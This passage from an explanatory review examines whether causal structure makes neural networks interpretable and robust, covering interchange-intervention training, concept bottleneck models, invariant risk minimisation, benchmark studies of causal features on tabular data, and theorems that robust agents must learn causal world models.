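| Converting units | 65.00% | 67.65% | 84.39% |
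| Correcting a misspelt word | 63.21% | 63.91% | 80.08% |

The average gain over ordinary T5 is 27.6 points by these figures (the paper's text gives 28.21), but ordinary T5 had less information to work with. For each unseen token, Huang and colleagues inserted into their model the average learned representation of every letter in it, which amounts to giving the model the token's spelling. ByT5, which always has the spelling, did better on all five tasks.

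T5 with interchange training did better on tasks that need both spelling and context. Some misspellings, such as "actuall", have more than one possible correction, and only the rest of the sentence shows which is right. T5 with interchange training corrected 46.55% of these, compared with 36.59% for ordinary T5 and 33.66% for ByT5. The evidence for interpretability is a set of plots in which representations of the same letter cluster together in the interchange-trained model but not in the ordinary one.

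In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) trained a network to predict blood glucose after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes. The causal model was a simulator of glucose and insulin in the body, and the network had one module for each of the simulator's 13 variables. The patients were also simulated, 200 for developing the network and 30 for testing it.

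The simulator contains feedback loops, which Esponera and Cinà removed by deleting terms from its equations. With this simplified simulator, interchange training lowered the average error at all four time points, from 30 minutes to two hours after the meal. But the results of the ten training runs overlapped with those of ordinary training, and Esponera and Cinà did not test for statistical significance. The deletions also changed the glucose values that the network had to predict, so it was trained on a simplified model of the body.

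With the original simulator, none of the four network designs improved on every measure at every time point. The best design had a typical error of about 39 mg/dL after two hours. An earlier model that used a different method had an error of about 35 mg/dL, though on only ten of the 30 virtual patients. The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that the method improves accuracy, and no evidence about real patients. The swap loss never reached zero, and the experiment's most useful result may be the breakdown of that loss by module, which showed that the match was worst for glucose in the blood, in the tissues and under the skin.

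Researchers have also applied interchange tests to language models when they think they already know the model's algorithm for a task. After "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". According to a published account of how GPT-2 does this, some components suppress the repeated name and pass the result to others, which copy the remaining name. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained GPT-2 further to concentrate this behaviour in a small circuit. Swaps in the suppressing components then matched the published algorithm 93.0% of the time, up from 64.5% in the unmodified model. Swaps in the copying components matched 99.5% of the time both before and after, but those components are so close to the output that this result is weak evidence about the earlier steps.

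### Labelled concepts that don't drive the output

A network can contain information that has no effect on its answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *pyvene*, a paper on a software library for interchange interventions, using phrases such as "Sarah walked because she". They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the gender of the name from a language model's activations. The probes were 100% accurate at almost every location in the network, but swapping activations changed the pronoun at far fewer locations.

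This is a problem for concept bottleneck models, which people often propose as a readable kind of network. Such a model first predicts human-named concepts, such as "has a yellow belly", and then computes its answer from those predictions. Proponents hope that people can read the concepts as the reasons for the answer.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, tested a standard concept bottleneck model on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 visual attributes as concepts. The model predicted 97.7% of the attributes correctly. They then set each attribute to "absent" in turn and measured how much the output changed. Attributes that the labels marked as absent accounted for 58.4% of the total change.

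An absent attribute can still affect the answer because the bottleneck passes on probabilities rather than yes-or-no labels. If a bird has no yellow belly and the model gives that attribute a probability of 3%, the label "absent" is correct, but the 3% still enters the calculation, and many such small numbers can add up. These probabilities can also carry information unrelated to the attributes they stand for. Someone who explained the answer by the present attributes alone would miss more than half of what influenced it, even though nearly every label was right.

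Rountree and colleagues' own network reduced the share for absent attributes to 8.7%. It represents each concept by a vector whose length indicates how strongly the concept is present, and a vector of length zero adds nothing to the output. This design gives the network an advantage on this test, because setting a concept's vector to zero changes little if its length is already close to zero. The researchers trained the network for the bird test without the causal alignment losses they propose, so the drop from 58.4% to 8.7% reflects the architecture.

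The paper tests the losses on two control tasks. In one, a plane follows another plane, and the concepts are "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". There are three main penalties:

- Necessity: switching on an absent concept should not change the output.
- Sufficiency: the separate effects of the present concepts should add up to the expert's output.
- Independence: the separate effects of all the concepts should add up to their joint effect.

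Suppose the network's pitch command is 0 with every concept off, 0.3 with only "climb" on, and 0.1 with only "lead pursuit" on. The two separate effects add up to 0.4. If the expert's command is 0.5, the sufficiency penalty is (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.01. If the network outputs 0.6 with both concepts on and the other concepts contribute nothing, the independence penalty is (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04.

The necessity penalty is a strange requirement for a concept that is supposed to be a cause. If "climb" controls the plane, switching it on during a dive should change the output, but the penalty discourages that change.

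Rountree and colleagues estimated how much of the output's movement came through present concepts by exchanging concept representations between real test inputs.

| Share of effect through present concepts | Plane | Driving game |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier concept network | 50.0% | 33.1% |
| New architecture, no alignment losses | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| New architecture with alignment losses | 94.5% | 89.8% |

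Two of the four plane concepts and one of the three driving concepts are always present, so the earlier network did about as well as it would if every concept had an equal effect. Most of the improvement came from the architecture. The losses added so little that the 95% intervals overlap on both tasks, though only just for the plane. But in the driving game, the new design's squared error was about 28 times the earlier network's (0.0419 against 0.0015), although both cars appeared to complete the track.

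The method depends heavily on correct concept labels. When Rountree and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels in a separate set of plane experiments, the share of the effect that passed through present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%. Concept accuracy hardly changed, so measuring it, which is the usual check, would not have revealed the problem.

Concepts can also affect one another. In a standard bottleneck, when a doctor changes "smoker" from no to yes, the predicted chance of lung cancer stays the same. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) adds a causal graph of the concepts, so that correcting one concept also updates the concepts it affects. On five datasets, the model was about as accurate as the alternatives in ordinary conditions and made better use of corrections when the inputs differed from the training data. The method requires someone to supply the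 graph and assumes that the graph includes all common causes.

Chen and Zhao treat a correction as an intervention, such as do(smoker = yes), but a doctor who corrects a record is usually reporting an observation. Interventions and observations support different inferences when the corrected variable is an effect. Learning that a patient has lung cancer makes it more likely that they smoked, whereas do(lung cancer = yes) leaves the probability of smoking unchanged.

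### Does a match reveal the network's real algorithm?

Geiger and colleagues say that causal abstraction shows how a network actually produces its behaviour, rather than how it might. The sum example gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose the ten assigned units store a and b separately, and the network adds all three numbers in a single step at the end. Swapping the ten units replaces both a and b, so the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The same holds for every pair of inputs, so the swap loss is zero even though the network never calculates a + b.

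One reply is that an abstraction is supposed to leave out detail. The causal model with a + b correctly predicts what happens when someone swaps those ten units as a group, and for some purposes that is enough. Narrower swaps can also tell the two networks apart. For example, swapping only the units that store a gives an output of 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. But a researcher has to think of an alternative before testing for it, and there may be many.

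More flexible methods make the problem worse. Researchers who study a finished network often search for the variable's location instead of assigning one, and they may transform the activations before making the swap. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026), for example, converts activations with a learned reversible function, swaps some of the converted numbers and converts the result back. The learned function could do the calculation that researchers then credit to the network.

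Suppose one layer of a network stores a, b and c, and the network then adds b and c before adding a. A converter could turn (a, b, c) into (a + b, b, c). The base (1, 2, 3) becomes (3, 2, 3), swapping in 9 for a + b gives (9, 2, 3), and converting back gives (7, 2, 3). The network then outputs 12, as the causal model with a + b predicts, even though only the converter added a and b.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that sufficiently complex converters could produce a near-perfect match in every model it tested, including models that couldn't do the task. With linear converters, which can only add and rescale activations, the match was near-perfect only in the fully trained model. These results suggest allowing only linear converters, but that rule assumes that networks store their variables linearly. It also wouldn't have helped in the sum example, where the converter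 is linear.

Interchange training largely avoids this objection, because engineers choose the units before training and can make the swap without a converter. A stronger objection is that the network may work differently on inputs that nobody has tested. In the digit experiment, the network with swaps restricted to the same position matched the causal model on 99.47% of swaps between training images, but only 16.88% of swaps between test images.

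In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in ordinary networks. They trained networks to read three-digit numbers in which each digit's ink colour tracked its size. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers did not match the digits' shapes 26% of the time, the same rate as for answers based on colour alone.

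Their remedy starts with a list of causal models that could explain the network. At each step, the procedure makes an edit for which the remaining models predict different results, then discards those that predicted the wrong one. It stops when the remaining models predict the same result for every permitted edit. If the true model was on the original list, those predictions are all correct. The procedure took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

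The guarantee fails if the true model was not on the list, for example because the network bypasses a unit that every candidate relies on. The procedure itself may not reveal this. Khanzadeh and colleagues found that 20 additional random edits exposed 69% of the invalid guarantees.

Researchers also have to know a suitable algorithm before training can start. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) contrasts interchange training, in which the researcher supplies the causal model, with a learner that has to find regularities in the results of interventions on a network. This learner can be used when no suitable algorithm is known, but because it isn't given an algorithm, it doesn't offer engineers a way to install one.

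Even a correct causal model can fail if engineers assign its variables to the wrong parts of the network. In the digit experiment, assigning them to layers near the output didn't work. With BERT, the early layers gave lower accuracy than the later ones. In the grid task, Geiger and colleagues found that the choice of units substantially affected the results.

A causal model can be partial, which is the best reply to the objection that this method needs a known algorithm. The model for the digit task leaves out handwriting, and the one for BERT has a single intermediate variable. But for every task in these experiments, somebody could already write down at least some of the right steps, such as following a pointer or reversing a string. It is much harder to say what the intermediate variables should be when a language model gives legal advice. The experiments also measured the structure at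 the end of training, so they don't show whether it would survive further training for something else.

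## Do predictions based on causes survive a change of conditions?

The second premise of the safety case is that causal structure makes a model more robust. Most of the earlier experiments on tabular data tested models under the same conditions as in training. Stronger evidence comes from data gathered in several environments, such as different hospitals, states or years. Researchers train a model in some environments and measure its error in another.

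### The case for relying on causes

If the mechanism that produces a target stays the same everywhere, a prediction rule that copies the mechanism should keep working whatever happens to the rest of the system. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the mathematical version of this idea before testing how useful it is. For a target Y, features X and a predictor f with parameters θ, the parameters that match the true mechanism are

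$$\theta_{causal} = \arg\min_\theta \ \sup_a \ E\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X)) \mid do(X = a)\big]$$

Here ℓ measures the error, and "sup" selects the intervention that makes the error largest. The causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error.

A linear example shows why. Suppose Y = β·X + ε, where β is zero for every feature that isn't a direct cause of Y, and the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². After the intervention do(X = a), a predictor with weights θ has an average squared error of

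$$\big((\beta - \theta)\cdot a\big)^2 + \sigma^2$$

If θ equals β, the first term is zero for every a, leaving only the unavoidable noise. If θ differs from β for even one feature, a large enough change to that feature makes the error as large as you like.

The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- The features include every direct cause of the target.
- No hidden influence affects both the features and the target. Otherwise, training would not recover β.
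- Environments differ only through interventions on the features, so the target's own mechanism never changes.
- The aim is to limit the worst possible error, over interventions of any size.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that the training environments together cover the full range of the causes. A curve fitted to patients aged 20 to 60 can give wrong predictions for an 80-year-old even if age works the same way throughout life. The guarantee is also only that causal knowledge leads to robustness, which leaves open whether a robust system must have causal knowledge.

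Protection against the worst case can be expensive. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example with one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0, 1)$$

N(0, σ²) is bell-curve noise with variance σ², where σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. In the first environment, the best predictor gives X₁ a weight of 1/11 and X₂ a weight of 10/11, and its squared error is 0.91. A predictor that uses only the cause, X₁, has a squared error of 10. But if someone sets X₂ to a million, the first predictor outputs about 909,000, while the causal predictor's error stays at 10.

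### Invariant risk minimisation

An engineer working with a table can select the columns that are causes, but a photograph has no such columns. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a network that learns to tell cows from camels by the background, since most cows in its training photos stand on grass and most camels on sand. Suppose the share of cows on grass is 80% in photos from one country and 90% in photos from another. The link between background and animal then differs between countries, while the link between shape and animal stays the same. Ordinary training pools all the photos, which discards this clue about which link is more reliable.

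Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to use the clue. It looks for a representation Φ of the input such that a single classifier w, applied to Φ, is the best possible one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

R^e is the error in environment e. This is hard to solve, because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. In the practical version, Φ produces the prediction itself, a dummy multiplier w stays fixed at 1, and a penalty replaces the constraints:

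$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

If scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there isn't zero and the model is penalized.

In the example with X₁ and X₂, the unstable rule, which is best in the first environment, has a total error of 1.90 across both environments. Its slope is zero in the first environment and −1.65 in the second, so its penalty is 2.73λ. The causal rule, which uses only X₁, has a total error of 30 and no penalty. The unstable rule's error plus penalty is 4.6 when λ = 1 and 275 when λ = 100, so the causal rule scores better only if λ is large enough. Accuracy in the training environments is a poor guide to choosing λ because it favours the unstable rule.

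According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the original guarantee for IRM covers linear models whose training environments are diverse enough. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski calculated how many environments are needed in a simple classification model. Some features in their model have the same relation to the label in every environment, and others have a relation that varies. Even with unlimited data from each environment, linear IRM finds the best invariant predictor only if there are more training environments than features with a varying relation.

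Suppose the varying features are the colour of the ground and the brightness of the sky, each with variance 1. In photos of cows, they average 2 and 1 in the first country, and 1 and 2 in the second. The averages for camels are the same but negative. Each feature's link to the label differs between the countries, but the sum of the two features averages 3 for cows in both, so it looks invariant. If cows and camels are equally common, a classifier based on the sum is right 98% of the time. If the animal's shape is a single feature with variance 1 that averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, a classifier based on shape is right only 84% of the time.

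The background therefore passes the invariance test and predicts better than the shape. In a third country where the averages for cows are −2 and −1, the background classifier would be right just 2% of the time. Adding this country to the training data would solve the problem, because no combination of the two background features predicts the label in the same way in all three countries. But real photographs have far more than two background features, and few datasets come from enough environments to rule out every combination of them.

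Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that there is always a non-linear predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor in training, but acts like an ordinarily trained model once the new environment is different enough. Its accuracy is close to zero where the unstable features' links to the label are reversed. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a predictor.

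Experiments were also discouraging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), by two of IRM's four inventors, tested how well nine algorithms, including IRM, handle new environments, using seven datasets and three ways of choosing a model's settings. When carefully implemented, ordinary training on the pooled data performed as well as the state of the art. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing settings such as λ.

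Vuong and colleagues give one explanation for results like this. With only a few training environments, nobody can check the conditions that would guarantee success in new ones. Adding a penalty to try to meet those conditions can also make the model worse in the training environments, even though a model that is optimal in every environment must be optimal in those too.

The theory's guarantee concerns the worst case, so average accuracy can hide the advantage it predicts. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tests another method based on a causal graph and reports average accuracy similar to that of its competitors, but higher accuracy than all the baselines in the worst environment.

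### How large the shift has to be

An example shows when it pays to ignore an unstable feature. It simplifies an experiment by Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. Let

$$y = x + s \cdot r + \text{noise}$$

where x, r and the noise are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The training environment has s = 1, so a model with both features learns to predict x + r, and a model with only x learns to predict x. In a new environment, their squared errors are (s − 1)² + 1 and s² + 1.

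| s in the new environment | Error using x and r | Error using x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5.00 | 2.00 |

Using x alone is better only when s falls below one half, so r is still worth using even if its link to y loses almost half its strength.

Since r appears in the equation for y, it is strictly a cause whose effect changes, and it stands in here for any feature with an unstable link to the target. The conclusion is similar if r is an effect. Suppose y = x + noise and r = s·y + noise, again with variances of 1 and s = 1 in training. A model with both features learns to predict (x + r)/2, and its error in a new environment is

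$$\frac{(1-s)^2 + (2-s)^2 + 1}{4}$$

This error is 0.5 in training and 3.5 at s = −1. The model that uses only x has an error of 1 at every value of s, as the theorem implies, but it has the lower error only when s is below about 0.38 or above about 2.62. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in their simulations, where causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

### Causal features on 16 real tasks

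Nastl and Hardt then tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks using tables of real data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used published research and advice from a medical practitioner to sort the features of each table. For the diabetes task, where the environments were people of different races, they sorted the features as follows.

| Feature set | Number | Examples |
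|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal (includes the causal set) | 17 | Obesity, diet, exercise, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, heart disease, health insurance |
| All | 25 | The above and two others |

A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature. When the target is diabetes, obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Anti-causal features are likely effects of the target. For example, diabetes raises the risk of heart disease, and the costs of diabetes encourage people to get insurance.

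Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for their main results. They used boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees), several kinds of neural network and methods designed for robustness. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, they also tried five causal methods, including IRM. They chose each model's settings using only data from the training environments.

Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the old and new environments on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features did better than those with the causal features on all 16, again within the margin of error. On seven tasks, the causal features were so uninformative that models using them mostly predicted the more common outcome.

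A model with low accuracy can still be robust if it loses little of that accuracy in a new environment. Models using only the causal features generally weren't more robust in this sense either. On seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less with all the features than with only the causal ones. The causal features led to a smaller drop only for predicting hospital deaths, where the model always predicted the more common outcome. Using all the features led to about the same drop as using the arguably causal ones on 15 of 16 tasks.

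In each of five tasks with anti-causal features (effects of the target), adding those features to the causal ones also improved accuracy in the new environment. On their own, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment.

IRM and the other causal methods never beat an ordinary model that used the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search the data for causes rarely found any. One algorithm, which looks for relations that stay the same across environments, returned causes in 1 of 6 tasks, and another returned them in 4 of 14 tasks.

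To check whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain their results, Nastl and Hardt moved single features in or out and tested 500 random feature sets per task. Smaller sets did better than the full set in only one task, which was predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. The sets that did better all left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, even though that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

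Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, sorted features in the same way, on tabular benchmarks that overlap with Nastl and Hardt's. The table gives the average accuracy they report in new environments. Group DRO trains a model to do better on the group in the data where it performs worst, and VREx penalises differences in error between environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
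|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
| Simple neural network | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
| Group DRO | 69.61% | 73.49% | 72.28% |
| IRM | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% |
| VREx | 56.62% | 63.53% | 63.06% |

The small causal set did worst with every method, but three of the five methods did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all the features. The two sets of results don't conflict, because Reddy and colleagues averaged over random settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt reported the best models they found. Together they suggest that most of the loss in performance comes from restricting a model to a few certain causes, which leaves out many probable ones, and that the remaining features add much less.

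### Were the causal features really stable?

Machlanski and colleagues replied that the features labelled causal had not met the theory's conditions. They used Nastl and Hardt's measurements for three tasks where causal features had done especially badly: income, public health insurance and voting. In the income data, place of birth and race counted as causal, but their relation to income changed a lot between environments. In the insurance data, the same was true of age and of difficulties with memory or eyesight. Many features in neither causal set shifted very little, and some did not shift at all, so they gave models reliable extra information.

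Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or hidden variables affected both the features and the target. A third possibility is that some causes have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which may improve teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. A causal model can represent this by adding whatever differs between the two states as another cause, but that means the original table was missing a cause.

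Machlanski and colleagues also criticise the study for labelling features causal without first checking that they were stable. Asking for stability across the training environments would be fair, though the algorithm that looks for such stability found causes in only one task. Asking for stability in the new environment would be circular, because a feature whose relation to the target changed there would not count as causal, and so causal features could never fail the test.

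Nothing in this exchange refutes the theorem, and Nastl and Hardt explicitly don't dispute it. Their experiments show that its conditions rarely hold in ordinary tables, so using only the known causes is bad advice there. The experiments don't show that a complete and correct set of causes would predict badly, because nobody had one. Machlanski and colleagues explain convincingly why the causal features did worse, but their own evidence that causal features can do better comes from a simulation in which they reversed the unstable link.

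### What missing causes do

Suppose the hospital's records from the first section leave out severity. A model trained on them would learn that 34% of treated patients die. If the doctors switched to deciding whom to treat by coin flip, that rate would fall to 25%, because the mix of severity among treated patients would change.

Including a feature that isn't a cause can reduce the prediction error. Suppose 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones arrive by ambulance, and the ambulance has no effect on survival. After the switch, the death rate among treated patients falls from 39% to 37% for those who came by ambulance and from 19% to 13% for the others. Both drops are smaller than the original nine points because arrival by ambulance provides some of the missing information about severity.

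Reddy and colleagues use hidden common causes to explain the success of models that use every feature. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X within each environment, but a hidden common cause makes Y fall as X rises in the pooled data. Ordinary regression, IRM, VREx and Group DRO all learned the wrong direction. The model learned the right direction when it was given summary statistics for each environment, such as the average of X. Adding a feature that carried information about the hidden cause improved the predictions further.

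The evidence from real data is less clear. Reddy and colleagues moved from smaller to larger feature sets and measured how often each quantity in their theory changed in the helpful direction when accuracy improved, which they call sign consistency. Concept shift, which is how much the relation between features and target varies between environments, had a sign consistency of 0.89 to 0.94 across all five methods. The information that the features carry about the target within an environment had a sign consistency of 0.89 for boosted trees and 0.64 to 0.78 for the other methods.

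These figures fit the theory, but another result doesn't. The theory implies that better models leave less of the features' information about the target unused. The amount of unused information fell in only 17% to 44% of cases, and boosted trees, the most accurate method, had the lowest percentage.

The estimates of concept shift in the 2025 preprint also can't be right. If I stands for mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another) and E for the environment, then

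$$I(X;E) + I(Y;E \mid X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E \mid Y)$$

must hold for any data. The estimates for the food stamps task add up to 2.23 on the left and 0.16 on the right. The error is almost certainly in I(Y; E | X), the concept shift, because a yes-or-no target can't carry the 2.12 units of information that the preprint reports for it. Hidden causes are still a plausible explanation for Nastl and Hardt's results, but these measurements don't establish how much of the shift they produce.

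### When a few examples from the new environment are available

The worst-case guarantee is for someone who knows nothing about the new environment. But a hospital adopting a model can often check it on a few dozen of its own patients first. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) asked when causal knowledge helps in this situation.

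Their example is a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. Engineers want to use it on patients with different skin tones, in whom one symptom relates differently to the disease. They don't know whether the other symptom does too. Causal knowledge therefore leaves two candidates, a predictor that uses only the causes and one that also uses the other symptom. The engineers train both on plentiful old data and use data from the new patients to choose between them.

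The result depends on the margin, which is how far the best candidate's error in the new environment is below that of the others. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues show that causal knowledge helps if

$$\text{margin} \gtrsim \frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{\text{number of labelled examples from the new environment}}$$

where the symbol ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor". The old data must also be plentiful, and the inputs mustn't change too much. Below this threshold, no method can reliably match the better candidate, even with just two candidates and unlimited old data.

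With two candidates and 100 new patients, the threshold is about 0.007, ignoring the constant. In the example with x and r, the two errors differ by |2s − 1|. At s = −1 the difference is 3, so a few labelled cases would be enough to drop r. At s = 0.499 the difference is 0.002, which is too small to detect with 100 patients, but choosing the wrong predictor would then increase the error by only that amount.

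The margin needed also depends on how the candidate is chosen. Picking the one with the lower error on n new patients can require a margin on the order of 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 patients. Kostin and colleagues reach the smaller threshold with a procedure that combines candidates and gradually rules some out.

When the margin is large enough, good causal candidates can reduce the number of new patients needed to learn a linear rule with d features. Getting within ε of the best possible error takes a number of patients proportional to d/ε when learning from new patients alone, but proportional to d with good causal candidates. For 20 features and ε = 0.01, that is a reduction from roughly 2,000 patients to 20, again ignoring constants. Kostin and colleagues also show that large changes in the mechanisms behind the features produce large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when conditions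 change a lot.

### Do the benchmarks contain the shifts that matter?

A benchmark can't show the value of ignoring an unstable feature if that feature stays useful in all of the benchmark's environments. Machlanski and colleagues cite 2024 work by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo on when unstable correlations reverse strongly enough for causal predictors to perform better. Nastl and Hardt's environments come from natural divisions in the data, so their results are informative about common differences between groups and places, but much less so about rare reversals, where the theorem's guarantee is most valuable.

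Nastl and Hardt say that the burden of proof is on supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where those methods succeed. They suggest tasks such as using hospital records to predict pneumonia deaths among people outside hospital, or predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. They also mention promising results on photographs of wild animals.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, built software to test one harmful kind of shift. When a dataset combines records from several sources and an outcome is more common in one of them, a model can use signs of the source to predict the outcome. If the link between source and outcome later changes, those signs become misleading. Tan and colleagues found that models trained in the ordinary way are vulnerable to this.

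It's also unclear how far the success of boosted trees extends. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that boosted trees handle shifts in hidden causes in real tabular data better than existing methods designed for new environments. But *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (July 2026) warns that boosting can learn patterns produced by hidden causes and lose accuracy when those causes change. It proposes slowing learning along the directions in which the features vary most together, since a hidden cause that affects many features should show up there. Training can then stop after the model has learned the useful patterns but before it has learned much from the hidden cause. The paper shows that such a stopping point exists when the boosted models are linear.

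## Must a robust agent have learned a causal model anyway?

Nastl and Hardt tested whether relying on causes makes a model robust, and in their tables it usually didn't. The reverse question is whether a system that copes well with a very wide range of changes must have learned what causes what, however its engineers built it. If so, any robust AI will have causal knowledge, and building it in by hand might be wasted effort.

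The idea goes back to a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, which people often cite as proof that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the theorem proves only that some optimal controller's actions are a fixed function of the system's state. That function could be trivial. Their own theorems concern causal models, and the proof relies on inferring probabilities from an agent's decisions.

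### Reading probabilities off decisions

Suppose an agent earns one point for correctly guessing Y, which it can't see and which is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Now suppose Y keeps its natural value with probability q, which the agent knows, and otherwise someone sets it to 0. Y is then 1 with probability 0.8q, so the best guess is 1 if q is above 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0 if it is below.

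An observer who doesn't know the 0.8 can work it out from the agent's guesses, even though each guess is only 0 or 1. They ask for the agent's guess at many values of q, find that it switches at 0.625, and calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

The same procedure reveals causal arrows and hidden variables. Suppose W might affect Y. The observer sets W to 1, repeats the procedure and finds that Y is 1 with probability 0.9, then sets W to 0 and finds a probability of 0.2. (When Y is usually 0, the observer mixes in setting Y to 1 instead.) The probabilities differ, so W affects Y. If there is a third variable, the observer holds it fixed too, which shows whether W affects Y directly or only through that variable.

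If W varies naturally and the agent's guess switches at q = 0.658, then Y is 1 with probability 0.76. W must then be 1 with probability 0.8, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. We can work out how often W is 1 from the agent's guesses about Y, even though the agent earns nothing for knowing about W and may never see it. Richens and Everitt's proof works backwards like this from the variables that directly affect the payoff to everything that influences them.

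Real agents make mistakes. Regret is the expected score an agent loses compared with the best possible policy, and in this game the wrong guess gives a regret of |1.6q − 1| points. An agent can therefore switch slightly too early or too late and still keep its regret below some limit.

| Regret allowed | Where the switch can come | Probability the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.80 |
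| 0.01 | 0.619 to 0.631 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.563 to 0.688 | 0.73 to 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.438 to 0.813 | 0.62 to 1 |

For small regret, the possible error grows in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt prove that this holds in general.

### The theorems and their conditions

Suppose an agent has zero regret under every shift in a large set. Richens and Everitt's first theorem shows that its policies then determine the exact causal graph and probabilities of everything upstream of the payoff. With small regret, its policies determine an approximate model whose errors grow linearly in the regret. The procedure may miss arrows with weak effects, but it doesn't add false ones. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret, for any payoff that depends on the modelled variables. The theorems apply however engineers designed or trained the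 agent, under these conditions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect anything else that affects the payoff. Labelling a photograph meets this condition, but steering a robot doesn't.
- At least one change to the environment would change the best decision. An agent with an answer that is always right has nothing to learn.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- It has low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on the environment's variables. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant, adding 3 to it or swapping yes and no. The game with q is a mixture of two of these, leaving Y alone and setting it to 0.
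- The environment is not one of a set of exceptions with probability zero. For example, if X changes only how spread out Y is, and the payoff depends only on Y's average, no decision will ever reveal X's effect.

The fourth condition is extremely demanding because it covers changes of any size, to hidden variables as well as visible ones. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, but they don't prove it.

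*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects to the condition that the agent knows the shift, because real agents have to detect changes through their senses, whereas this one receives the intervention as a direct input. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known shift is strictly easier than adapting to an unknown one. An agent that can adapt without being told about the shift could be told and ignore the information, so the theorem covers that agent too. This is a good reply on whether a causal model is necessary, but anyone using the procedure on a real agent still has to describe each shift to it or produce the shift in its surroundings.

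Causal models can also help an agent that doesn't know what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents possible shifts as interventions on a causal model, and the agent tracks the probability of each combination of shift and current state. The paper shows that the best achievable score keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on, at least when the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead.

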